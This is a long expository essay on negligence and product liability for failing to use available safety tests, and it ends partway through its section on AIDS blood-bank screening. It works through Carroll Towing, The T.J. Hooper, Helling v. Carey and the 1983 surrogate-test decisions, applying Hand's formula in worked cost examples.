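# When a New Safety Test Becomes Available: Negligence, Product Liability and the Duty to Use It

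## How the law judges a failure to test

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most claims concern something the defendant did, but some arise because a firm did not use an available test that would have revealed a danger before it hurt someone. For example, a blood bank might skip a screening test, or a software company might ship a program without running an available tool for finding flaws.

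A claim over a failure to test may fall under negligence or strict product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless.

### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is seldom in dispute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under American tort law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Harm usually means bodily injury or property damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) points out that risky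 conduct that injures nobody gives rise to no claim, so a firm that skips a test owes nothing in negligence if no harm results.

A failure to test matters to both breach and causation in a negligence claim. On breach, the court decides whether the standard of care (the level of precaution the law required at the time of the conduct) included using the test. On causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened if the test had been used. This requires proving that the test would more likely than not have found the danger, and that someone would more likely than not have acted on the result.

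### How much precaution is enough

The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug working nearby adjusted her lines badly, all six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C* near her bottom. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. She sank, although two tugs with pumps were nearby. Her owner sought damages, and one question was whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce the award.

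Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution makes the owner liable when

B < P × L

Hand offered the algebra tentatively and discussed its terms in words, without figures. P rises when a storm threatens or when harbour workers are constantly moving barges. B includes more than the bargee's wage, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and he has to go ashore sometimes. Given the wartime traffic and the short January days, the court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away.

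A bargee who goes below to look for leaks is performing a test, and the formula extends to other tests with some adjustment on both sides. Few tests find every danger. If a test detects a share d of the dangerous cases, using it removes only d × P × L of the expected loss, and if an older check already catches some of those cases, only the extra ones count. B also grows. A false positive, a result that reports a danger where there is none, may mean discarded goods or a needless second investigation, and waiting for results has a cost of its own. With c for the price of running the test, f for the expected cost of false positives and w for the cost of delay, the condition becomes

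c + f + w < d × P × L

In an invented example, one unit in a thousand will cause a loss of £1 million, so P × L is £1,000 per unit. The test costs £50 a unit and takes no appreciable time, but it wrongly rejects 5% of sound units worth £4,000 each, which brings the total cost to about £250 per unit. If the test catches 60% of the dangerous units, it removes £600 of expected loss per unit, and omitting it is a breach under Hand's formula. If it catches only 20%, it removes less expected loss (£200) than it costs, and a reasonable firm could omit it.

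### Proving that the test would have helped

A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the breach is clear. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit considered the hole in the barge separately from its sinking. The bargee's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest from him. The owner therefore recovered in full for the hole. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called the tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

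A claim over a failure to offer a test may fail if the test would probably have missed the problem. In the California Court of Appeal's *Simmons v. West Covina Medical Clinic* (1989), a doctor had not told a pregnant patient about the AFP blood test, and her child was born with Down's syndrome. The mother alleged that she would have ended the pregnancy had she known. The doctor and the clinic conceded negligence for the purposes of their motion but still won, because the court required a better than even chance that the test would have revealed the risk. Among women under 35, the test identified only about 20% of those at risk, so it would more likely than not have missed this case. The court distinguished an earlier California case about Tay-Sachs disease, in which a properly performed test would very probably have disclosed the risk.

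The majority worried that a looser rule would encourage "costly and unreasonable overtesting". This worry had some basis, since a positive AFP result led to amniocentesis, which carried a higher risk of injury to mother and fetus. Presiding Justice Spencer dissented and would have applied the "lost opportunity" doctrine, which most courts that had considered it accepted for patients whose doctors had deprived them of a chance of survival. Some of those courts treat the lost chance as the injury itself. The claimants wanted the 20% figure to affect only the size of the award. The majority replied that the comparison with a patient's lost chance of survival was a poor one because no treatment could have cured the child's condition.

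The more-likely-than-not rule fits badly with Hand's formula. A cheap test that detects a fifth of the cases of a grave danger may well be worth its price, and if it is, a firm breaches its duty each time it omits the test. Yet no victim can prove that the test would probably have prevented their injury unless they have evidence that their own case was easier to detect than most. Without such evidence, the firm would owe nothing to any of a thousand victims, even though the test would have saved two hundred of them from injury.

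### What the rest of the trade does

Courts rarely have good numbers for P or d, so evidence of custom, meaning what most members of a trade or profession do, is often easier to get. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care, because a court may find that the whole trade was too lax. American lawyers associate this principle with the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

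Ausness (2012), in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, describes *Hillrichs v. Avco Corp.*, an Iowa case about a man whose hand was caught in the rollers of a cornpicking machine. The machine had no emergency stop, and the manufacturer showed that no other cornpicker on the market had one either. The claimant answered that a stop device would have cost less than fifty dollars when the machine was built, and that printing presses, which also use rollers, already had them. He won damages for the additional injury caused by not being able to switch the machine off quickly.

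Doctors and lawyers are a partial exception. Choi explains that courts hold them to customary care, so they are liable only for departing from an established practice, and following a minority school of practice can be enough to meet the standard. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI developers too, while their methods are changing fast. Under the ordinary standard, Choi says, a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. Most litigation over unused tests involves tests that are no longer cutting-edge research but are not yet commonly used.

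### Strict product liability, and why knowledge returns

A claimant in strict product liability does not have to show that anyone was careless. The court instead asks whether the product departed from its own design, had an unsafe design or lacked a proper warning. *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability* (Spradley, 1983) gives the two usual reasons for the rule. Makers can spread the cost of accidents through insurance and prices, and they are better placed than consumers to find and reduce risks. In principle, a contaminated vial is therefore defective whether the maker tested every vial or none.

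Some dangers, though, are impossible to find when the product goes on sale, and courts have disagreed about who should pay for the harm they cause. Spradley separates hazards that nobody has yet recognised from hazards that are known in general but undetectable in the individual item. The drug DES was an unrecognised hazard, because millions of women took it before anyone linked it to cancer in their daughters. Blood carrying hepatitis was for a long time the standard example of a known hazard that suppliers could not detect. A new screening test makes the most difference for this second kind of hazard, because it lets suppliers tell a bad unit from a good one.

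New Jersey's highest court gave opposite answers within two years on whether manufacturers could defend themselves by arguing that a danger was unknown to science. In *Beshada* (1982), as Ausness recounts, it refused to let asbestos manufacturers make that argument, partly because it thought liability would push makers to discover risks sooner. Critics called this an impossible burden. In *Feldman* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the court held that the scientific knowledge available to the maker did matter, but required the maker to prove that the information was unavailable. Most American courts now take the *Feldman* approach. The European Union's comparable development-risk defence excuses a manufacturer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.

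This brings testing back into strict liability on different terms. A defendant in negligence can argue that the test was too expensive or produced too many false alarms. If a working test existed, that argument is much less useful to a manufacturer who must prove that the defect could not have been found. The difference is smaller in American law, where, according to Choi, reasonableness now governs most of product liability.

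### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Much of the argument about what a maker could have known uses the phrase "state of the art", which causes trouble because it is used in several ways. Spradley counted at least six. The ones that matter for testing are trade practice (what firms in the industry do), technical feasibility (what they could do with existing means) and scientific knowledge (what researchers have established).

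Suppose researchers publish a method for detecting a contaminant in 2010, a supplier starts selling a workable kit in 2013, and most manufacturers adopt it by 2016. A manufacturer that sells an untested, contaminated product in 2014 has kept up with the state of the art if the term means trade practice, but not if it means technical feasibility or scientific knowledge. If it had sold the product in 2011, it would have fallen behind only in the scientific sense. Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, found that the effect of a state-of-the-art defence on product safety depends on whether courts define the state of the art by customary practice or by technological advancement.

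It can be unclear whether a safety device was feasible, as the Texas case *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* shows. A man died when he was thrown from a bass boat and the boat circled back and struck him. A "kill switch" would have stopped the engine. Racers had used homemade ones for more than thirty years, but nobody was selling them to the trade when the boat was sold, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the seller could not feasibly have fitted one. Ausness agrees with the result but notes that Boatland was a retailer, which probably could not have developed its own switch, whereas a large boat manufacturer might have been able to.

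### The date, and the facts that decide a case

Trials happen years after the events, and by then the danger is usually obvious. In strict liability cases, American courts have disagreed about which date's knowledge to apply. Spradley cites one decision that assessed the state of the art at the time of manufacture and another, from California, that let the jury evaluate a design with the hindsight available at trial. Even a court that has settled on the earlier date may struggle to say what was known then. In *Feldman* the evidence built up from a 1956 study of mice to complaints from doctors in 1963, and the court left the jury to decide when the manufacturer should have recognized the danger. This is a question of constructive knowledge, which means the law treats a defendant as knowing what reasonable inquiry or testing would have revealed, so a firm cannot use its failure to run a reasonable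 test as an excuse for not knowing.

Courts judge negligence as of the date of the conduct, and *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how much that date can matter. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. Their spinal anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep germs on the glass from reaching the needle. Phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had checked each ampoule by eye. He could have had the phenol dyed a deep colour so that any leak would show.

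Five facts about an unused test recur in these disputes: its accuracy, the burden of using it (including expense, false alarms and delay), the defendant's access to it, trade practice, and the date the court uses to decide what the defendant should have known. The claimants in *Roe* had a strong case on accuracy and burden. The defence conceded that deep dye would probably have exposed any dangerous leak, and using it would have taken one sentence of instruction to a nurse. Access was less clear. The maker of the ampoules used the method and analytical chemists knew of it, but Graham had never heard of it as a precaution. Trade practice was mixed. Some other hospitals used the dye, but Lord Justice Somervell thought it would be wrong to infer negligence from that alone.

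The men lost because their operations took place in 1947, four years before a textbook first alerted the profession in Britain to the risk from invisible cracks. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." In Hand's formula, a competent anaesthetist in 1947 who had inspected the glass would have put P, the probability of harm, close to zero, and so would have had no reason to take even a precaution that cost almost nothing.

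## Tugboat radios and the glaucoma test: when following custom was no defence

Dr Graham escaped liability in *Roe* because anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that invisible cracks were dangerous. The defendants in two well-known American cases, one concerning tugboats and the other an eye clinic, did know of the danger. They argued that their trades did not generally use the device that would have revealed it, and both lost.

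### The tugs without working radios

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and its pumps failed. Both barges sank on 10 March after their crews had got off safely.

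The government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington, Virginia, at ten in the morning and ten at night. Each tug's master had his own radio receiver aboard, but the *Hooper*'s was practically useless before she sailed and the *Montrose*'s was a home-made set in poor order. Neither tug received a forecast on 8 March.

In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931), Judge Coxe tried the claims of the coal owners and the barge owner against the tug company. He found that both barges had been unfit for sea, so their owner had to bear part of the loss. He did not fault the tug masters' reading of the sky and the barometer, and he thought that turning back once the storm broke would have made matters worse. The case against the tugs therefore depended on whether they should have had working radios.

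The evidence on causation was unusually good. Four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left the Virginia Capes on the same afternoon, and all four put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and all three had received weather reports by radio. Coxe concluded that none of them would have stopped without those reports. His conclusion goes slightly further than the testimony, because one master had also disliked the look of the weather and the other two admitted that seeing other tugs turn in had influenced them. But the master of the *Montrose* said he "certainly" would have gone in if he had heard the same reports, and the master of the *Hooper* said "quite likely", though he later qualified his answer.

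No statute required tugs of this type to carry a receiver, so Coxe looked at what other tugs did. One master testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios. Many of the sets belonged to the masters, but Coxe thought their use was so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice", and he held that the tug company had a duty to supply effective sets. On his view of the facts, the company lost because it had not followed the custom of its trade.

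### Why Hand's version is a rule about new devices

The company appealed to the Second Circuit, where Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, upheld the result but rejected the finding about custom. Only one line equipped its tugs with radios, he wrote, and the other owners relied on their crews, if they relied on anybody. Both judges used the same record, but Coxe counted tugs that had a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who paid for and maintained the radios. Coxe's opinion is inconsistent about who owned the radios, since it describes the one on the *Menominee*, one of the sheltering tugs, as both the company's equipment and the master's personal property.

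Hand then held that the company could not defend itself by arguing that the business had not yet generally adopted receivers. Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but a whole trade may be too slow to take up a new device, and some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

The disagreement about custom affects when a new device becomes compulsory. If the duty depends on near-universal use, as it did for Coxe, an owner can wait without risking liability until almost every competitor has a radio. If all the owners wait for each other, the duty may never arise. On Hand's reasoning, the duty can begin while only some of the trade has the device, if the device is good enough.

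Hand gave three reasons why the tugs should have carried radios. A suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and greatly protected the tow. That protection mattered more to these tugs than to most vessels because their barges stretched half a mile behind them and could hardly manoeuvre in bad weather, and the master had no other way of learning what weather was coming. The forecasts were free to any vessel within two or three hundred miles.

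Hand gave no price for a set and no failure rate. He wrote that an adequate set "can now be got at small cost", but that was in July 1932, more than four years after the voyage. The relevant date was that of the voyage, March 1928, and his opinion alone does not establish what a good marine receiver cost then. Coxe's findings supply most of the missing evidence, because so many masters were carrying their own radios that sets can hardly have been rare or ruinously expensive in 1928.

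The sentence about universal disregard, which later judges quoted most, went further than the case required. Because some tugs had radios and others did not, Hand could simply say that those with radios "were right, and the others too slack". A court can accept that reasoning and still refuse to require a test that nobody in the trade has adopted.

### Should custom count for more, or less?

Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, criticised Hand's treatment of custom. He argues that when an accident arises out of a consensual arrangement and negligence is the right standard, courts should treat custom as "conclusive evidence of due care" unless the contract provides otherwise (quoted in Blocher, 2012, *Order Without Judges*). He still defended custom across a wide range of tort and contract cases in a later essay, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*.

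This position makes most sense where the potential victims are also the customers. A barge owner who wanted tugs with radios could have asked for them and paid a slightly higher towing rate. If barge owners seldom did so, they may have thought the radios were not worth the money, and they knew their business better than a judge who sees only the barges that sank.

Epstein's rule might not have saved the tug company, though. If Coxe was right about the custom, the company had departed from it, and if Hand was right, there was no settled custom to treat as conclusive. The rule is also harder to apply to the owners of the coal, because their contracts were with the barges and they had no direct say in what equipment the tugs carried.

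Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts rely too much on custom, and that this taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy conventional technology. Their example is a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way of stabilising the heads of people with back injuries after car accidents. Her method permanently damages the spine in 20 of every 1,000 patients, while the customary method injures 50 and costs the same. Yet they think that doctors who use the customary method might defeat all 50 claims by pointing to custom, while those who use Jane's might have to pay all 20.

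They propose that courts either stop giving custom any special status and compare costs and benefits instead, or give worthwhile innovations the same protection that custom enjoys. They accept that custom makes facts easier to find, protects defendants from the whims of juries and makes verdicts more predictable, but they think these gains are small compared with the value of a major invention.

Hand's rule deals with only part of their complaint. It stops a firm that omits a new device from using custom as a complete defence, but it does not protect a firm that replaces the customary device with a better one and then has an accident. A tug owner took no legal risk by adding a radio. A laboratory that replaces an old test with a more accurate one is closer to Jane's position, because the new test will still miss some cases, a few of which the old one might have caught.

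### The patient under forty

The main exception to Hand's approach was medicine, where courts judged doctors by customary practice. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, explains that courts deferred to doctors because judges and jurors could not evaluate technical judgments themselves. A patient could overcome a defence of custom either by bringing experts who criticised the usual practice or by showing a blunder that any layman would recognise, such as a sponge left inside her after surgery.

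Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists, Dr Carey and Dr Laughlin, in 1959 for short-sightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She came back in 1963 complaining of irritation and returned many times in 1967 and 1968, and the doctors blamed the lenses. In October 1968 Carey tested her eye pressure and field of vision for the first time. She had open-angle glaucoma, a disease in which fluid drains poorly from the eye and the rising pressure slowly damages the optic nerve. It has few symptoms, and the damage is irreversible. At 32, Helling had lost essentially all her peripheral vision, and her central vision had shrunk to about 5 degrees by 10. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

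Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test the eye pressure of patients under 40. Carey put the incidence of glaucoma at about one in 25,000 or less below that age, compared with two to three per cent above it. The jury found for the doctors and an appeal court agreed, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 1974.

Hunter (1974) wrote for six of the nine judges in *Helling v. Carey*. He accepted the figure of one in 25,000 but said that this one person was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. The pressure test was simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, it required no judgment, and he had no doubt that it would have revealed the disease. He quoted Hand's sentence about universal disregard and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of damages to be decided at a new trial.

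Hunter relied on a part of Hand's opinion that had not been needed to decide the tugboat case. Nobody had testified that any ophthalmologist routinely gave the test to young patients, so Hunter could not say that some had been right and the others too slack. His point about equal protection also leaves out probability. A patient over 40 had roughly a one-in-forty chance of having glaucoma, but his reasoning entitles a patient with a one-in-25,000 chance to the same test.

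He was also too confident about the test. An ophthalmologist in Seattle told Peizer that people can have high pressure without glaucoma, that a low reading does not rule the disease out, and that the instrument sometimes scratches the cornea. The point about low readings is still correct. The Health Plan, an American insurer, tells patients that pressure measurement should not be the only test for glaucoma, because people with the disease may have normal pressure.

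Justice Utter, joined by two colleagues, agreed that Helling should win but disliked calling her doctors negligent. He wrote in his concurrence that they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed, and that it was illogical for judges without medical training to say they had failed to take reasonable care. He thought the court was really choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, and he preferred to say so and impose liability without fault. He would have limited that liability to cases where a simple, well-known and harmless test gives definitive results, and where the disease is treatable if found early and irreversible if not. Doctors could insure against such claims, and the category was narrow enough for them to know what risk they were covering.

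Peizer objected that strict liability would make it hard to decide which bad medical outcomes deserve compensation, for example when a doctor takes a calculated risk to prevent something worse. Utter's conditions partly meet this objection, since they cover only omitted tests of a particular kind. His approach would also have changed doctors' incentives. After a finding of negligence, every ophthalmologist in the state is expected to start testing. Under strict liability, those who thought the test a waste of money could go on omitting it and compensate the rare patient who lost her sight. If they were right about the cost, this would be cheaper for everybody.

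### Working the numbers for 25,000 patients

Neither opinion in *Helling* compared the cost of routine testing with the harm it would prevent. Hand's formula from *Carroll Towing* gives a way to make this comparison. Suppose one of 25,000 patients under 40 has glaucoma that is still treatable. Peizer found that optometrists around Seattle charged $5 to $10 for a glaucoma test, so the price used here is $7.50. The other values are illustrative: 5% of healthy patients have a high reading, each of them needs a further examination costing $100, and the loss of one patient's sight amounts to $250,000.

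Testing everybody costs $187,500. If the test always finds the disease and false alarms cost nothing, it prevents a loss of $250,000, so omitting it is a breach. But if the false-positive rate is 5%, about 1,250 healthy patients get worrying results, and examining them costs another $125,000. The total cost of $312,500 then exceeds the loss prevented, so omitting the test is reasonable. At these prices, the break-even false-positive rate is 2.5%.

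However, the price a clinic charges may be the wrong figure to use. Ophthalmologists already owned the instrument because they tested their older patients with it, and a patient such as Helling was already at the appointment. One more test might have cost only a few minutes of somebody's time, say $2. On the other hand, some patients with glaucoma have normal pressure, so the test will not find every case. The table shows how these changes affect the result.

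| Assumptions | Cost for 25,000 patients | Loss prevented | Is omission a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 test, false alarms cost nothing, finds every case | $187,500 | $250,000 | Yes |
| $7.50 test, $100 per false alarm, finds every case | $312,500 | $250,000 | No |
| $2 test, $100 per false alarm, finds every case | $175,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| $2 test, $100 per false alarm, finds 60% of cases | $175,000 | $150,000 | No |

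Two other assumptions matter at least as much: the value of the patient's sight and the number of tests she needs. A jury might well value a young woman's sight at $500,000, which would make omitting the test a breach in all four rows. But glaucoma can begin at any age, so one normal reading at 20 is weak evidence that she is free of it at 35. If doctors repeat the test every five years between 20 and 40 and still find only one case, the cost is four times as high, and omitting the test is reasonable in every row even if her sight is valued at $500,000.

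So the majority may have reached the right answer, but it lacked the evidence to know whether it had. Utter mentioned that a high reading calls for other tests, but neither he nor Hunter counted them.

Peizer worried that the same reasoning would require many other simple, safe and fairly cheap tests, including blood counts, urine analysis and electrocardiograms. He estimated that a batch of them would cost $150 to $300 per patient. For 25,000 patients, that is $3.75 million to $7.5 million, although the tests would find other diseases too. He also cited cases where courts had excused doctors for much larger risks, including a 1% chance of a bad reaction to a tuberculosis drug. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because avoiding the drug's risk would have meant giving up the treatment, whereas avoiding Helling's meant briefly pressing an instrument against her eye. A tiny probability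 of harm can justify a precaution if the precaution is cheap enough, so the cost of the false alarms matters a great deal.

### The legislature replies, and the court holds on

Doctors in Washington asked the legislature for help, and in 1975 it passed a statute requiring patients suing for malpractice to prove that the defendant had failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". According to a House committee report, the bill as first introduced would have restored the law as it stood before *Helling*. Peizer, writing that year, believed that the statute had largely succeeded and that *Helling* could survive only as a modest ruling that laymen are competent to judge a medical practice when it rests on little more than a statistic.

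The Washington Supreme Court read the statute differently in the case of Elisabeth Gates. Gates was 54 when she went to an eye clinic in 1972 with blurring and gaps in her vision. Her eye pressure was borderline for glaucoma, and her severe short-sightedness doubled her risk. The doctor looked at her optic nerves through undilated pupils, saw nothing wrong and told her everything was all right. He could have dilated her pupils with drops or tested her field of vision, both cheap and safe procedures. She returned twelve times over two years before the clinic diagnosed glaucoma, and by then she was functionally blind.

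In *Gates v. Jensen*, Horowitz (1979) held that *Helling* was still good law. He pointed out that the first draft had measured doctors against what their colleagues "practiced", and that the legislature had replaced this word with "possessed". Ophthalmologists possessed the skill to dilate a pupil, even if they did not customarily do it in such cases. Justice Dolliver, dissenting on this point, thought that changing one word could not have defeated the bill's stated purpose. Dolliver's reading is more natural, given the committee report. Horowitz's reading would let a court require almost any procedure that doctors know how to perform.

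But *Gates* was an easier case than *Helling* on its facts. The patient was older and at high risk, and her first readings were high, so the probability of finding something was far greater than one in 25,000. Her doctor had also relied on direct ophthalmoscopy alone. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (1996) later reported that ophthalmologists using only this method detected fewer than half of all glaucoma cases. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide, instead of declaring the doctors negligent itself. The jury was to be instructed to weigh the tests' cost, difficulty, reliability and risk to the patient, which is close to Hand's formula in ordinary language. The court also held that the doctor should have told Gates about her high readings and the other tests, so that she could choose for herself.

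A second statute, which governed claims arising after June 1976, referred to the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider. The court considered it in *Harris v. Groth*. Barbara Harris's doctor had treated her eye inflammation with steroids, which can cause glaucoma in some people, and had never tested her eye pressure. Utter (1983), now writing for the court, noted that a select committee's draft had said "average" where the final statute said "reasonably prudent". He concluded that the legislature had considered and rejected a standard based on professional practice, so what doctors actually do was only some evidence of what they should do.

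Harris still lost. Her proposed instruction would have let the jury speculate about any "additional tests" when her case concerned only one, and it did not tell them to assume the training of an ophthalmologist. Utter added that patients would need an expert to testify that a reasonable doctor would have acted differently, except in unusual circumstances like those in *Helling*. Under the ruling, a patient may argue that the whole profession is too lax, but she usually needs somebody with relevant expertise to testify in support.

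The profession's custom may not have been what the witnesses in *Helling* said it was. In the early 1980s the law professor Jerry Wiley published a survey in which many ophthalmologists reported that they had already been testing younger patients before the ruling. These answers should be treated with caution, because doctors asked about their past practice after a well-publicised judgment have some reason to remember themselves as careful. If the answers were accurate, *Helling* was much more like the tugboat case than the judges realised, and Helling's lawyers could have disputed the custom that their own experts accepted.

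### How far other courts defer to doctors

Few American courts followed Washington's example of declaring a universal medical practice negligent. Custom still carries great weight in most states and often decides the case. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* notes that courts also accept the methods of a "respectable minority" of doctors. A new test can therefore bring a long period in which doctors are safe from liability whether or not they use it. Blood banks later claimed the same deference for their decisions about screening donors.

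The rule has been loosening, however. Some states now let juries decide, with the help of experts, what a reasonable doctor would have done. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose restatements of the law influence courts, has adopted a standard of "competent" care for malpractice. Peters (2024), who advised the drafters, defends the new wording and argues from evidence on jury behaviour that jurors can apply it responsibly.

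English law was at first even more favourable to doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

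The House of Lords qualified this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. She said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether failing to do so would have been negligent. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the alternatives. He expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and the boy's family lost the case.

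Barbara Helling would probably have lost in England too, both before and after *Bolitho*. Her doctors could have shown that their whole profession followed the same practice, and the profession justified not testing young patients by comparing the risks. An English judge could have overruled it only after finding that the comparison made no sense, which would have required figures for follow-up costs and missed cases that nobody gave the court in Washington.

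## AIDS and the blood banks: an imperfect substitute test

In 1983, American blood banks had to decide whether to use a test that might keep AIDS out of the blood supply. Unlike the court in *Helling*, they had figures on accuracy and cost, but they and government scientists disagreed about almost all of those figures. Most banks refused to use the test. Patients who caught AIDS from transfusions later sued, and courts in New Jersey, Colorado and Maryland reached different results.

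### A test for a different virus

Doctors first reported AIDS in the United States in 1981, mostly among gay men and people who injected drugs. In July 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks disease, reported three cases among haemophiliacs, who used a clotting product made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. In December it reported a case in a baby who had received blood from a donor who later developed AIDS.

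Regulators approved the first test for the virus itself, now called HIV, in March 1985. Before then, blood banks could use only a surrogate test, which detects another characteristic common among people who have a disease or are at risk of it. The most promising one detected an antibody to the core of the hepatitis B virus. Hepatitis B spreads in the same ways as HIV, so the two infections were common in the same groups of people. A positive result meant the donor had caught hepatitis B at some time, which made HIV more likely but did not prove it.

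CDC scientists recommended the core test to the blood banks at a meeting the agency called in Atlanta on 4 January 1983. The New Jersey Supreme Court reported their figures in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The antibody was present in 88% of gay men with AIDS, in every drug user with AIDS, and in 79% of gay and bisexual men without AIDS. The CDC estimated that about 5% of other healthy men would also test positive, and the banks would lose them as donors.

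The banks doubted that the test would catch so many dangerous donors. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV And The Blood Supply* (1995), an official review of the episode, compares the CDC's claim that the test would detect 90% of donors with AIDS with rival estimates of 25% to 40%. The reviewers found neither figure reliable, because the CDC had not published its data and the rival studies had measured how common the antibody was in groups where most people did not have HIV, such as residents of San Francisco districts with many gay men. In early 1985 the CDC finally published a study of donors whose blood had apparently given somebody AIDS, and 62% of them had the antibody.

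The CDC's summary of the meeting, which the Institute of Medicine reprinted, lists added expense among the drawbacks of surrogate tests. New York's blood programme estimated the price at $3 a test. In 1984 a task force heard figures ranging from $2.50 for plasma collectors to $12 per donation of whole blood.

The banks had other objections. Some of their representatives did not accept that blood transmitted AIDS. The banks also feared shortages, especially of rare blood types from ethnic groups in which hepatitis B was common, and they did not know what to tell a healthy donor who tested positive. Finally, they feared that people at high risk would give blood to find out whether they had AIDS. This last objection mattered most for safety, because an imperfect test that attracted enough infected donors would make the supply less safe. But if the test caught 62% of infected donations, the number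 of those donations would have had to reach more than two and a half times its original level before patients were worse off.

Nine days after the meeting, the American Association of Blood Banks, the Red Cross and a third blood banking organisation advised their members against routine laboratory screening for AIDS. Dr Joseph Bove, who chaired the association's committee on diseases spread by transfusion, had told the meeting that he was unconvinced blood could carry AIDS. In a report to the association that same month, he wrote that he had little doubt more transfusion cases would appear, and that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time".

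### Whether the test was worth its cost

Hand's formula shows which of these disagreements mattered most. Volunteers gave about 13 million units of blood a year, according to the Colorado Supreme Court in *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992). Suppose the core test ruled out 5% of those units and each lost unit cost $100 to replace (an invented figure). Testing and replacement would then cost $104 million a year nationally at $3 a test, or $221 million at $12.

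The test's benefit depends on how many patients were catching AIDS from transfusions. In June 1983 the blood banking organisations put the risk at one case per million patients. A medical journal article in February 1984 gave a crude rate of one per 100,000, based on diagnosed cases. Miller's *Strict Liability, Negligence and the Standard of Care for Transfusion-Transmitted Disease* (1994) cites a later estimate of 7,250 cases transmitted in 1984, about one per 400 patients. The table assumes three million transfusion patients a year and a test that catches 62% of infected donations.

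| Estimated risk per patient | Cases a year | Cases prevented | Cost per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (June 1983) | 3 | 2 | $56 million to $119 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (February 1984) | 30 | 19 | $5.6 million to $12 million |
| About 1 in 400 (later estimate for 1984) | 7,250 | 4,500 | $23,000 to $49,000 |

The jury in *Snyder* valued one couple's loss at $1.35 million. At that value, omitting the test was reasonable under either estimate available at the time, but a clear breach under the later one. Halving the test's accuracy or doubling its price would not change the result in any row.

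The early estimates were too low because AIDS takes years to appear, so doctors had diagnosed only a small fraction of the people already infected. Many experts thought the delay was about a year, or two to three at most. Even a delay that short should have worried them, because diagnoses were doubling every six months. If infections were growing equally fast, a one-year delay meant about four new infections for each new diagnosis, and a two-year delay meant sixteen. On the assumptions above, the test was worth using once the true number of cases was about four times the diagnosed number at the lower price, or nine times at the higher price. By early 1984, a careful bank had a good but not overwhelming argument for testing.

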